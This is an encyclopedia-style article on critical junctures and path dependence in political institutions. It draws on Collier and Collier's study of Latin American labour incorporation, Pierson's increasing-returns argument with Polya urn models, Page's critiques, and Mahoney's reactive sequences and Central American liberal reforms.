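# Critical junctures and path dependence in political institutions

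## What the terms mean and where the theory began

In political science, a critical juncture is a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than before or after to determine an institution's later course. Path dependence is the process that makes those choices hard to undo. Loosely, the phrase means only that earlier steps constrain later ones. In the narrow sense, which most of the theory relies on, each step makes it harder to turn back. Writers usually combine the two ideas. During the juncture several courses are open and a group chooses one, and path dependence explains why their successors still follow it half a century later.

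Critical junctures and path dependence both belong to historical institutionalism, a school that explains political arrangements by tracing how they came into being. Its members use the word "institution" broadly. In *Critical Junctures*, a handbook chapter on the concept, Capoccia includes organisations, formal rules and public policies, along with larger configurations such as political regimes, so a union federation, a pension law and a one-party state all qualify. According to Capoccia, the school's various definitions of a critical juncture share the claim that events concentrated in a short period have a crucial effect on outcomes much later. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), by Capoccia and Kelemen, gives a long list of research that makes such claims, on subjects including welfare states, American constitutional law, the European Union's budget and the end of the Cold War.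 Capoccia and Kelemen complain that most of these researchers used the term rather casually.

### How eight countries brought labour into politics

*Shaping the political arena* (1991), by Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier, did the most to give the term "critical juncture" a working method. It compares Brazil, Chile, Uruguay, Colombia, Peru, Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela. By the early twentieth century, export booms and the first factories had given much of Latin America a working class that could stop railways, ports and mines. Governments at first answered strikes mainly with police and troops, but later, at different dates in different countries, they gave unions a legal and regulated place in public life. Collier and Collier called this change the incorporation of labour. They treated each country's incorporation period as its critical juncture and traced its effects on parties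 and regimes over the following decades.

Their main distinction is between incorporation by the state and incorporation by a party. Under state incorporation, officials used ministries and labour law to build a union movement that they could supervise, and they tried to keep workers out of party politics. Under party incorporation, the leaders of a party or political movement offered workers rights and benefits in return for their support. Party incorporation had three varieties, depending on whether those leaders mainly sought workers' votes, also built strong ties to unions, or mobilised peasants as well. Each of the four resulting types includes two countries.

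| Countries and incorporation periods | Type of incorporation | Legacy |
|---|---|---|
| Chile 1920–31, Brazil 1930–45 | State: officials built supervised unions and discouraged party ties | Many parties, increasingly polarised between left and right |
| Uruguay 1903–16, Colombia 1930–45 | Party: leaders of an old party sought workers' votes, with weak union ties | Stable two-party elections, with social conflict outside them |
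| Peru 1939–48, Argentina 1943–55 | Party: leaders of a new populist movement tied unions closely to it | Stalemate, as opponents repeatedly kept the populist party from power |
| Mexico 1917–40, Venezuela 1935–48 | Party: leaders mobilised peasants as well as workers, and promised land reform | Broad parties of the centre that kept most conflict within bounds |

Brazil and Mexico show how much the paths could differ. After taking power in Brazil in 1930, Getúlio Vargas founded a labour ministry, recognised only one union per trade in each district, and funded the system with a compulsory levy on wages. He did not try to build a mass party until the very end of his rule. When competitive elections returned in 1945, no broad centrist party had secure support among workers, and rival politicians competed for them in an increasingly divided system until the army took over in 1964. In Mexico,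 Lázaro Cárdenas, president from 1934 to 1940, backed strikes, distributed land on a large scale and gave unions and peasant leagues their own sections inside the governing party. His successors moved to the right, but the unions and leagues stayed in the party, which governed until 2000.

The pairs make this more than eight separate national histories. Uruguay was small, urban and comparatively prosperous, while Colombia was large, rural and poor. Yet in both countries an old party courted workers without building a strong union wing, and the two traditional parties went on dominating elections while more radical unions grew outside them. Wealth or social structure can hardly explain a likeness between two such different places. But each type of incorporation includes only two countries, so anything else a pair shares could also be the cause. Uruguay and Colombia both had durable two-party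 systems before any politician courted the unions, which may explain a good part of what came after.

Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, judged that the study's general propositions about how labour incorporation affected later regimes justify leaving out much of each country's history. Other scholars can check these propositions against rival hypotheses.

### The parts of the explanation

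In their framework chapter, *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, Collier and Collier (1991) define critical junctures as periods of significant change that typically occur in distinct ways in different countries and "which are hypothesized to produce distinct legacies". Because the legacies are hypothesized, calling the years 1930 to 1945 a critical juncture for Brazil is a causal claim about what came later, and that claim can turn out to be false.

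Collier and Collier's framework also includes what precedes the juncture. Antecedent conditions are the existing features of a case that limit or shape what can happen. In Latin America, these included the size of the working class, the landowners' grip on government, and the parties already active. These conditions also give the researcher a baseline, without which a pattern that predates the juncture can be mistaken for a result of it. A cleavage, meaning a deep and lasting social conflict, or a crisis grows out of these conditions and triggers the juncture. In Latin America, the conflict between workers and employers overlapped with one between middle-class reformers and the old landed elite. The reformers needed allies, which is a large part of why unions suddenly looked worth courting.

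The legacy is the lasting institutional result of a critical juncture. Collier and Collier distinguish the mechanisms that produce a legacy from those that reproduce it, and both from the stability of its core attributes. In Argentina, stalemate arose from the reaction to Juan Perón rather than directly from his years in power. Officers overthrew him in 1955 and banned his party. The stalemate continued because Peronist voters and unions remained too numerous for anyone to govern comfortably without them, while the army remained unwilling to let them govern. A researcher therefore has to explain its origin and its persistence separately. Collier and Collier hold that every legacy must end at some point, and they treat its duration as something to investigate.

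Path dependence is the name for that continuing process. James Mahoney, who compared the regimes of Central America along similar lines, wrote that after the selection of one option "it becomes progressively more difficult to return to the initial point". The narrow sense of the term, unlike the loose one, requires this difficulty to grow over time. A Mexican president would have found it harder to remove the unions from the governing party in 1960 than in 1940, because by then union leaders had careers, budgets and seats in Congress that depended on the arrangement, and employers had come to rely on the industrial peace that came with it.

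Critical junctures are supposed to be short, but those in the table run from nine years in Peru to twenty-three in Mexico. Capoccia and Kelemen answer that a juncture need only be brief relative to the path that follows it. Mexico meets that standard, with some sixty years of legacy after 1940. But Capoccia points out that absolute length matters too, because the longer a juncture goes on, the likelier it is that structural constraints will re-emerge and narrow what people can decide. Cárdenas's reforms came near the end of the twenty-three years, after a new constitution, the founding of an official party and several presidencies had already closed off many options. One could argue that Mexico had several junctures, or that the real one was shorter than the dates in the table.

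### Where the idea came from

The idea that a few moments shape the course of history is much older than the term "critical juncture". In *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, Collier and Munck trace it back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of "switchmen" setting the tracks along which action then runs. Karl Polanyi, in his 1944 history of the market economy, distinguished "critical periods" from the "connecting stretches of time" between them.

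Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan developed this idea into a research programme in 1967. They traced the differences between the party systems of Western Europe's democracies to three "crucial junctures" in each nation's history. During the Reformation, rulers and churchmen fought over control of the church within the national territory. After the French Revolution, state-builders and churches fought over mass education. In the early Industrial Revolution, landed interests fought the rising merchants and manufacturers of the towns. The outcome of each conflict shaped the next. The later fight over schools was mild where a Protestant ruler had already absorbed the church into the state, as in Scandinavia, but it often left a large religious party behind where the Catholic Church had kept its independence. Lipset and Rokkan concluded that the parties competing in the 1960s still largely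 reflected the divisions of the 1920s, and that those divisions had far older roots.

In 1971, Sidney Verba described the same logic as a "branching tree" of political development, in which a choice at one fork determines which forks come next. Lipset and Rokkan's cases fit this image better than their wording does. They wrote of "decisions and developments" but, as Capoccia and Kelemen observe, in largely structural language that left little room for choice. Lipset and Rokkan also said little about why a settlement should outlast the people who made it.

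Political scientists drew on economics to explain persistence. Paul David, writing on the QWERTY keyboard, and W. Brian Arthur, using models that include drawing balls from an urn, had shown how small early events can lock a market into one of several technologies. Collier and Collier, Mahoney and others cited this work. Capoccia credits it with two effects. It supplied mechanisms, such as increasing returns (each step along a path raises the relative benefit of staying on it), which made it credible that a distant decision could still matter. It also led scholars to start from the moment of choice and consider the paths people could have taken but did not, whereas Lipset and Rokkan had looked backwards from the party systems that existed.

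The theory borrowed from economics does not fully suit politics. In Arthur's and David's examples, the decisive events are small, such as a few early purchases or a typing course, and the people behind them are obscure. Political institutions are seldom founded that way. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that even in fluid times some people's decisions matter far more than others', so political scientists do better to study powerful decision-makers than an accumulation of small accidents. The cases of Vargas and Cárdenas support this argument.

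### The dual model and its opponent

In what Capoccia and Kelemen call a dual model of institutional development, path-dependent processes keep institutions stable for long periods, interrupted occasionally by brief phases of flux when much larger change becomes possible. Not all historical institutionalists accept this model. Some find that the important changes come slowly, as when legislators add new rules on top of old ones (layering) or leave a rule unadapted as circumstances change (drift).

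The older alternative to the dual model is functional explanation, which holds that an institution exists because it serves some present need. On this account, governments consult unions because an industrial economy requires someone to bargain with. Another version replaces need with power and holds that an institution exists because it suits whoever is strong now. Researchers using either version look for the cause in the present and expect the institution to change soon after the needs or the balance of power do.

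Rational choice institutionalism, which models politics as strategic choice by people pursuing their own ends, is a related but more careful view. In Thelen's description, its scholars emphasise institutions as coordination mechanisms that sustain an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Historical institutionalists emphasise how an institution emerged from a particular sequence of events and remains embedded in it. Thelen thinks the two schools overlap more than their disputes suggest, and the labour cases show why. An equilibrium can explain why Mexican union leaders stayed in the governing party year after year. But equilibrium alone cannot explain why Mexico arrived at this pattern, since Brazil and Argentina settled into quite different ones.

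Collier and Collier also require the researcher to test a historical explanation against what the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called constant causes, which produce the same result anew in every period. Suppose that Chile's polarised politics came from its mining camps, which concentrated militant workers in the 1920s and still did so in the 1960s. Polarisation would then have persisted whatever officials did between 1920 and 1931, and it would not be a legacy of those years. The strongest evidence for a historical explanation comes from cases in which the constant cause fades but the institution remains.

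Even then, a functional explanation can be true but incomplete. By the 1960s the Mexican arrangement did serve the needs of union leaders, party managers and employers, but it had created many of those needs itself by making careers and businesses depend on it. Someone who studied Mexico only as it was in 1965 would have seen that the institution suited its surroundings, but not that it had shaped them.

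Two questions follow, and most of the theory addresses them. One is what makes a choice last. An answer has to identify who bears the cost of reversing the choice and why that cost grows, since saying that it "became entrenched" only restates that it lasted. Most scholars have worked on this question, as Capoccia and Kelemen note, because economics had given them such good tools for it.

The other question is how anyone can know that a choice was open. Collier and Collier acknowledged that junctures vary. Some leave leaders "considerable discretion", while in others the apparent choice is deeply embedded in antecedent conditions. Later scholars disagree about which is normal. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe junctures as shocks that magnify small institutional differences already present between countries, so the decisions made during the shock explain less. Capoccia, by contrast,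 cites Thomas Ertman's study of Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which widened the franchise and redistributed seats in Parliament. Ertman found popular and elite demand for reform as far back as the mid-eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in prosperity or national emergency, but for decades it produced no such act. He concluded that reform came from a series of decisions between 1827 and 1835, in which the personal choices of two Tory leaders, Peel and Wellington, were central. Other historians think that pressure for reform had built up continuously over a long period and was released in those years. Both readings fit the fact that the Act passed, but they differ over whether Parliament would have kept its old franchise if Peel and Wellington had chosen otherwise, which cannot be observed.

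## Increasing returns in politics

The best-known account of what makes a political choice last comes from Paul Pierson, an American scholar of the welfare state. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) distinguishes two senses of path dependence. In the loose sense, earlier steps merely constrain later ones. This sense is sometimes useful. For example, a union that has organised 40 per cent of its potential members is in a different position if it once had all of them than if it once had a tenth. But the loose sense allows an earlier step to move later events in any direction, including the opposite one, and Pierson thought it might mean little more than "history matters". He adopted the narrow sense, in which a step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more likely. He quotes Margaret Levi's image of a tree, whose climber can move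 from one branch to another but tends to follow the branch on which she began.

Pierson then defined the narrow sense of path dependence as increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes further steps along it more likely. Under this definition, a claim of path dependence can be false in a particular case, and economists had already worked out much about when it holds.

### The urn

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with the Polya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

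At the start, red's expected final share is 1/2. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and red's expected final share rises to 2/3, because the expected share after any draw equals the share before it. With r red balls among n, the next ball is red with probability r/n, which raises the share to (r+1)/(n+1). Otherwise the share falls to r/(n+1). The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is r/n. The first draw therefore moves the forecast by a sixth, and only later draws can move it back. If the urn had started with 50 balls of each colour, a first red draw would have moved the forecast only to 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent. Red's chance of ending up in the majority would then be 54 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the small urn.

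After 98 draws, the small urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. Yet the proportion of red balls settles down in each run, because adding one ball to a large urn hardly changes the mix.

Pierson concedes in a footnote that this urn is a special case, because the chance of drawing a colour exactly equals its share. He suspects that models with only two possible end states come closer to many social processes. In such a model, the majority colour comes up more often than its share, for example because the odds of drawing red are the square of the ratio of red to black. With two red balls and one black, the chance of red is then 80 per cent instead of 67, and with three red and one black it is 90 per cent instead of 75. Once one colour is clearly ahead, its share grows until nearly every ball is that colour. Countries likewise settle on driving either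 on the left or on the right, whereas they can settle on almost any mix of public and private schools, as in the first urn.

Pierson took from W. Brian Arthur a list of four properties of such processes. The urn is unpredictable because its 99 possible results are equally likely, so even an observer who knows the rule and the starting balls cannot forecast the outcome. It becomes inflexible as the number of balls grows. Ten extra black balls cut red's share from 67 to 15 per cent when there are two red balls and one black, but only to about 65 per cent when there are 200 red and 100 black. Early accidents also do not cancel out, because the first draw changes the chances for every later draw. A fair coin's chances never change, so the expected long-run share of heads is still one half even if the first toss lands heads.

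The urn model has no payoffs, so it cannot show the last property, possible inefficiency. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, added payoffs in a model where newcomers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. In an illustrative version, half the newcomers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone. Newcomers follow their own taste until one technology leads by three adopters. If B gains that lead, even newcomers who prefer A get more from B, so everyone chooses B from then on. On average, one technology reaches this lead after nine adoptions.

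Now suppose that each adopter of B adds 2 instead of 1. After a hundred adoptions, B would be worth more than 200 to everyone, and A only about 110. But if the first three newcomers all lean towards A, which happens one time in eight, the fourth gets at least 11 from A and at most 10 from B, and A's lead grows after that. Everyone therefore ends up with the worse technology, even though each newcomer chose sensibly.

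### Where the returns come from

Arthur thought that only some technologies have increasing returns. He named four conditions that produce them, and the economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions meet all four.

Large set-up costs give people a reason to stick with one option. A government that pays pensions out of current contributions had to register workers and employers before it could begin. If it later wants to move to individual savings, it must ask one generation of workers to pay twice, for their parents' pensions and for their own. Learning makes a system work better as people gain experience with it. Judges and lawyers who have spent their careers on one civil code have skills that would lose much of their value under another. Coordination effects arise when an option becomes more useful as others adopt it, as an official language does with each clerk and court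 that uses it. With adaptive expectations, people act on their guess about which option will win, and so help it win. In elections where only the leading candidate in each district gets a seat, voters often desert a third party they expect to lose, which contributes to its defeat.

North added that institutions support one another. A set of rules encourages certain kinds of organisation, whose members then press for further rules that suit them. If the rules reward piracy, he observed, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Pierson concluded that path dependence is often stronger in such interlocking sets of institutions than in any single institution.

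### Why politics is especially prone

Pierson argued that four features of politics make increasing returns common there, probably at least as common as in the economy.

Political action is usually collective. Most of what a government provides reaches people whether or not they helped to win it, so they are tempted to leave the effort to others. Joining a party or a campaign makes sense mainly if enough others will join, and an organisation that already has members and money looks like a safer choice. Pierson's evidence is Theda Skocpol's count of every American voluntary association that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that for groups open to one sex). She found 58 since the 1830s, of which 26 were still above the threshold in the late 1990s. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above it for at least five decades and ten were still above it. These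 figures show that large associations often last, but not that increasing returns are the reason. An association may also last because the need that founded it does, and Skocpol counted only groups that had once grown very large.

Politics also has many formal rules, which are hard to escape and bind even those who dislike them. People adapt to the rules and invest in them, which makes any alternative harder to adopt. American health insurance is an example. In Jacob Hacker's history, summarised in *Path Dependence* (Page 2006), Franklin Roosevelt won public pensions in the 1930s but not national health care. Wage controls in the Second World War then stopped firms from raising pay but not from adding benefits, so firms short of workers offered health cover. Unions and workers came to expect it, other employers followed, and the health-care industry developed around firms as its customers.

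People who hold political authority can use it to gain more. Delegates to Mississippi's 1890 constitutional convention adopted a poll tax and a literacy test, and officials used these rules to keep most Black citizens off the electoral rolls. The people with the strongest reason to repeal the rules could no longer vote against the politicians who defended them, and the arrangement lasted until Congress intervened in the 1960s. Pierson regards this use of authority as a source of path dependence distinct from those that Arthur and North described. Drawing on John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley, he adds that power becomes harder to see as it becomes more unequal. When the weaker side expects to lose, it stops fighting openly, and an observer may mistake its silence for consent.

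Finally, politics is opaque. Firms can use their accounts to identify mistakes, but governments have no measure as clear as profit. If crime rises after legislators lengthen prison sentences, supporters can conclude that the sentences are still too short, while opponents can conclude that long sentences do not work. When evidence is this ambiguous, people tend to keep the information that fits their existing view of politics and discard the rest, so the view itself becomes path-dependent. Their friends and colleagues often hold the same view, which makes it even harder to abandon.

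### Why correction is weaker than in markets

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had argued that important path dependence is rare in markets. In the example above, if B is worth more in the long run, its owner can sell the first few copies at a loss and recover the money later, and investors will lend against that prospect. If nobody could have known at the time that B was better, adopting A was not an avoidable mistake, and they consider it of little importance.

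Pierson accepts that the first point has some force for products that a firm can own. But many of the benefits of increasing returns lie outside any one firm, as when an industry clusters in a city, and no entrepreneur can patent a constitution or borrow against the future gains from an honest civil service. Markets far-sighted enough to correct errors depend on such institutions. On the second point, whether anyone could have known better may matter to a policymaker, but a historian asking why a society took one path still has to explain even an unavoidable mistake.

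Competition and learning ordinarily correct mistakes in an economy, but both are weaker in politics. People cannot leave a badly run justice ministry for a competing one. Voters learn slowly because they take part only occasionally, their votes express their views only crudely, and years may pass between a decision and its effects. Politicians with an election in two years have little reason to make sacrifices now for a benefit that will go to a successor.

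Founders also deliberately make institutions hard to change. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Some founders want to constrain opponents who may win the next election, but the political scientist Terry Moe pointed out that they can often do so only by constraining themselves as well. Others bind themselves because the promise is valuable. A king who accepts parliamentary control of taxation can no longer seize his subjects' wealth at will, which gives them a reason to create more of it.

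Pierson acknowledges in a footnote that change may be easier in politics in one respect, because a government can order everybody to change at once, which no market can do. He cites Britain's shift to metric units, but gives the example little weight because switching costs were low and the main difficulty was coordinating people. Even so, the shift is incomplete, and British road signs still give distances in miles.

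Pierson bases his case that politics is prone to increasing returns mostly on how politics works. He admits that the claim is hard to test, since a claim about a whole country's path involves many variables and very few cases. In his account, institutions keep changing within limits until something erodes the processes that sustain them, which Mahoney and others call mechanisms of reproduction. He also separates path dependence from critical junctures. A juncture probably needs increasing returns to be critical, but a minor event at the right time can also start increasing returns.

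### Page's urns

Scott Page, who studies complex systems, accepted that history matters in politics but thought his colleagues had misidentified the cause. In his urn models, a process has increasing returns if drawing a ball of one colour raises the chance of drawing that colour next time. He used these models to show that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for the long-run outcome to depend on history.

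Page uses an urn holding one maroon ball and two brown to show that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence. A maroon draw adds one ball of each colour, so maroon's share rises from 1/3 to 2/5. A brown draw adds only brown balls, and the number added rises each round, from two in the first to four in the second and six in the third. Both colours have increasing returns, yet brown always takes over in the end. Page compares this to early cars. Steam, electric and petrol cars all became cheaper and better served as more people bought them. But petrol could be carried in a can to the farms where much of America lived, and Page thinks it would win almost every time if history were run again.

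The other urn contains one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing red lowers the chance of red on the next draw from 1/4 to 1/5, and the same holds for the other colours, so no colour has increasing returns. But painting the red balls maroon and the green balls brown gives the Polya urn again, so the split between the two pairs depends on the early draws. The outcome depends on history because drawing one colour makes its partner more likely, just as institutions support one another in North's account.

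The second urn weakens Pierson's argument less than it seems to, because the pair of colours has increasing returns even though neither colour has them alone, and Pierson had already placed the strongest path dependence in sets of complementary institutions. A scholar who studied only one institution in a set might well miss the increasing returns. The first urn is a more serious problem, because showing that an institution gained support as it grew does not show that a rival could have won. For Mexico's union-based governing party, or for employers' health insurance in America, showing that a rival could have won requires separate evidence from before the institution pulled ahead that another course was open.

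Page also disputes the common view that the Polya urn shows why the order of events matters. In four draws, the sequence maroon, maroon, maroon, brown has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is 1/20. The sequence brown, maroon, maroon, maroon also has a probability of 1/20, and both leave four maroon balls and two brown. Once an observer knows how many of each colour came up, knowing the order does not improve the forecast. Page calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of "path". It is compatible with Pierson's claim that early draws have larger effects, because the first draw changes the forecast much more than the hundredth. But it does not capture what historians usually mean when they say that one event had to come before another.

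Page makes the order of past choices matter by letting the weight of early choices grow. In his "burden of history" urn, each past draw adds balls of its colour in every later round, and older draws add more. The first draw eventually decides the colour of about half of all the balls, the second about a quarter, and so on. An institution would behave like this if it gathered more agencies, professions and habits around it as it aged, which is roughly how Mexico's party unions became harder to remove between 1940 and 1960. Increasing returns can therefore produce real path dependence if the returns to an early choice grow with its age.

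Page's other main criticism is that scholars credit the winning option's appeal when harm to its rivals matters more. He bases this on a small model of typewriter buyers. If each purchase of a QWERTY machine makes QWERTY more valuable without making a rival keyboard less valuable, people who like the rival keep buying it, and its long-run sales do not depend on who bought what first. But if each purchase makes the rival less valuable, early sales can shut it out. Page attributes such harm to limits on money, time, space and attention, which force a choice. The wartime wage controls in Hacker's history worked partly this way, because they removed one way of competing for workers.

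Pierson defined increasing returns in terms of benefits relative to other options, which rise whether the chosen path gets better or the alternatives get worse. But the distinction changes what a researcher should look for. Evidence that American workers liked their employers' insurance is weaker than evidence that the growth of that insurance made a public scheme harder to pay for, or deprived it of supporters.

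Page sets a further test for claims about the very long run. By a standard theorem of probability, a system's long-run pattern does not depend on where it began if it has a finite number of possible states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. If a country could always move between democracy and dictatorship, however rarely, and the odds never changed, it would eventually show the same mixture of the two whatever its founders did. Page adds that this may take too long to be meaningful. Path dependence in political institutions is therefore a claim about decades or centuries, and researchers should say how long they expect the effect to last.

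### Who chooses the side of the road

Capoccia and Kelemen, who would rather study powerful decision-makers than small accidents, object to how economists describe the start of the process. They quote Arthur's example of an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers at first choose more or less at random, but a dog running into the road or the timing of a traffic light may put one side ahead. Once that side is far enough ahead, everyone else joins it.

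European countries seldom chose a side of the road this way. After some years of confusion in France, the Paris authorities ordered traffic to keep right in 1794, and Napoleon's armies later carried the rule to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany and elsewhere. But Capoccia and Kelemen do not deny that accidents sometimes matter.

The objection is historically accurate, but it weakens the island example more than the mathematics. Arthur defines small events as those outside the observer's knowledge, so a decree can be "small" to an economist who models only drivers. The urn model can also include a ruler, as someone who can add many balls at once. Adding forty red balls to an urn with five of each colour raises red's share from 50 to 90 per cent. Adding them to an urn with 500 of each raises it only to 52 per cent. Increasing returns would then explain why a ruler's decision matters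 so much early on, but not which decision the ruler makes.

A later ruler needs far more force than an earlier one to get the same result, but may still succeed. Sweden drove on the left until 1967. Voters had rejected a change by a wide margin in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963. Officials then spent four years altering junctions, buses and signs and teaching the public the new rules, and the whole country changed sides on one September morning.

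## Self-reinforcing and reactive sequences

Sweden's change of sides fits the urn model well enough, but much political history does not. A government acts, its opponents retaliate, someone else responds to them, and the result is unlike anything anyone chose at the start. Mahoney's *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000) broadened the concept of path dependence to cover both patterns.

He reserves the term "path dependence" for cases in which a contingent event starts either a lasting institutional pattern or a run of further events, and what follows is close to inevitable. To claim this, a researcher has to show that early events affected the outcome far more than late ones, that prior conditions do not explain the opening event (this is what he means by "contingent"), and that the process then deviated little from its course.

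In a self-reinforcing sequence, each step strengthens the existing pattern. In a reactive sequence, each event is a reaction to the one before, often against it, so the direction can change. One decision can start both. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), an essay on Mahoney's article, cites the American Interstate highways as an example of persistence, because the federal programme of the 1950s favoured cars over trains and it is now hard to create a passenger railway that pays its way. But engineers also routed the new roads through crowded city districts, and residents organised against them. San Francisco's supervisors cancelled several routes in 1959, and the governor of Massachusetts halted Boston's in the early 1970s. In 1973 Congress let cities spend the money on public transport instead, and Boston now has a rail line on land the state had cleared for a motorway.

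A researcher can tell the two kinds of sequence apart by how their events are connected. In a self-reinforcing sequence, going back should get harder every year, as it did for anyone who wanted to revive American passenger trains. A reactive sequence need not show this trend, and the evidence is in whether each event caused the next, for example whether Congress would have changed the law in 1973 without the protests.

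### Four reasons why an institution lasts

Mahoney distinguishes four mechanisms of reproduction, and each implies a different ending for the institution.

Under the utilitarian mechanism, people keep an institution because they calculate that the disadvantages of leaving it would outweigh the benefits. Britain counted twelve pence to the shilling and twenty shillings to the pound long after France and the United States had adopted decimal currencies, because its tills and ledgers used the old units. Such an institution should end when competition makes it too expensive to keep, or when people learn that the alternative is better than they had thought. The British government announced the change to decimal currency in 1966, after South Africa and Australia had switched, and completed it in 1971.

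In the functional mechanism, an institution persists because a larger system comes to rely on it. Unlike ordinary functional explanation, in which the need comes first, Mahoney's account allows the institution to begin by accident and to serve the system less well than an option that people passed over. Conscription in Cold War Europe became functional in this way because generals planned to meet a Soviet invasion with large reserves that volunteers could not supply. Such an institution should end when a shock changes what the system needs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, most western European governments stopped calling up conscripts. Sweden stopped in 2010, but its government decided in 2017 to start again, three years after Russia took Crimea.

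In power-based explanations, an institution persists because it strengthens a group that uses its added strength to defend the institution, even if most people would prefer something else. From 1849 the kingdom of Prussia sorted voters into three classes by the tax they paid, and each class chose the same number of electors. In 1908 the top class contained about 4 per cent of the voters and the bottom class about 82 per cent. The landowners and businessmen who benefited from these rules sat in the chamber that would have had to change them, and it rejected equal suffrage as late as May 1918. Such institutions should fall when the groups they favour weaken and those groups' opponents gain strength, as Prussia's franchise did within days of the revolution in November 1918.

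People may also keep an institution because they think it is right, which Mahoney calls legitimation. George Washington gave up the presidency after two terms, largely because he was tired of it. Thomas Jefferson then treated this as a precedent, and each president who followed it made a third term look more improper. An institution kept this way should end when beliefs change. But when Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, beliefs about the limit had probably not changed much. Many voters seem to have feared a change of leader in wartime more than they minded a third term, and by 1951 the limit was part of the Constitution.

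The Roosevelt case shows how easily a researcher can argue in a circle, inferring from an institution's end that whatever sustained it must have weakened. The Prussian example is better evidence because military defeat and naval mutiny weakened the old elite before the franchise was abolished, and historians can document both events without mentioning the franchise. An institution's own effects can also wear away its support without any outside cause, a possibility that Avner Greif and David Laitin later modelled.

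### From flooded mines to railways

Mahoney illustrates reactive sequences with the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone's account of English industrialisation. The English had burned coal for heat for centuries, because their country was cold, short of forest and rich in coal near the sea. Miners used up the seams near the surface and dug deeper. The deeper pits filled with water, so their owners wanted pumps, and in 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to drain a mine near Dudley. The engine wasted nearly all its fuel, but this hardly mattered at a mine, where coal in pieces too small to sell cost almost nothing. Because engines were already in use in the mines, engineers had a reason to improve them, and James Watt patented a far more fuel-efficient design in 1769. Better engines made coal cheaper to mine, and cheap coal made iron cheaper. Cheap coal and iron then made possible the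 railways and steamships that carried factory goods to distant buyers.

Each event in this chain created a problem or an opportunity, and the next event was a response to it. People who bought coal to heat their houses in 1600 did not intend to bring about railways. The responses also depended on local conditions. For example, many mines in northern China were dry, and their owners worried more about fire, a problem pumps would not solve.

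The later links, though, include a feedback loop. Engines lowered the price of coal, and cheap coal made it worth installing engines in more places. When the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, its main business was carrying coal. That part of the chain has increasing returns, so Mahoney's distinction works better for individual links than for whole histories.

### Liberal reform in Central America

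Mahoney's own case combines the two kinds of link. In his book *The legacies of liberalism* (2001) and his article *Radical, Reformist and Aborted Liberalism* (2001; published in Spanish as *Liberalismo radical, reformista y frustrado*, 2011), he asks why five small neighbouring countries with a common colonial past and a similar place in the world economy had such different regimes in the twentieth century.

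Mahoney's explanation centres on reforms made mainly between 1870 and 1930, though Costa Rica's began much earlier. Governments that called themselves liberal turned communal land into private farms that grew coffee or bananas for export. Mahoney scored each government's strategy from 1 to 3 on how much communal land it privatised, the size of the farms it favoured, and how much force it used.

| Country and leading reformers | Land privatised | Farm size | Force | Total | Later regime |
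|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala: Barrios, 1873–85 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Military rule, 1954–86 |
| El Salvador: Zaldívar, 1876–83 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Military rule, 1948–79 |
| Nicaragua: Zelaya, 1893–1909 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Personal dictatorship, 1936–79 |
| Honduras: Soto, 1876–83 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Rule by patronage, 1932–82 |
| Costa Rica: Carrillo, 1838–42; Guardia, 1870–82 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Democracy since 1949 |

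He calls totals of 7 and 8 radical and totals of 4 reformist.

In Guatemala, moderate liberals took power in 1871. Their president, Miguel García Granados, depended on the army that Justo Rufino Barrios was building in the west to put down revolts. During a war with Honduras, García Granados twice left Barrios in charge while he went to the front, and Barrios used the opportunity to enlarge the army and confiscate the church's property. As president, Barrios revived colonial labour drafts that forced villagers to work on plantations. Coffee exports tripled under his rule, and by 1890 large plantations made up more than half of all coffee farms.

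The process then became self-reinforcing. Planters needed soldiers to supply labour and keep order. Soldiers also allowed them to expand at the villagers' expense, which created more disorder to police. El Salvador followed the same course after its government privatised all communal land. From 1912 a new National Guard policed the countryside, almost entirely in the western coffee districts. Of the four mechanisms, power fits best, since officers and planters both gained from the arrangement and could defend it.

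Reactions then turned these militarised states into military regimes. When Salvadoran peasants rose against the landowners in 1932, the army killed about 30,000 people and began to govern directly. Protest in the cities in the 1940s persuaded officers to replace one general's personal rule with rule by the army as an institution. In Guatemala, reformers who governed from 1944 tried to redistribute land, and in 1954 a CIA-backed coup overthrew President Jacobo Arbenz. Mahoney thinks the army would probably have acted without the CIA, because the land reform had already turned it against Arbenz. If he is wrong, his account leaves a major step between Barrios and military rule unexplained.

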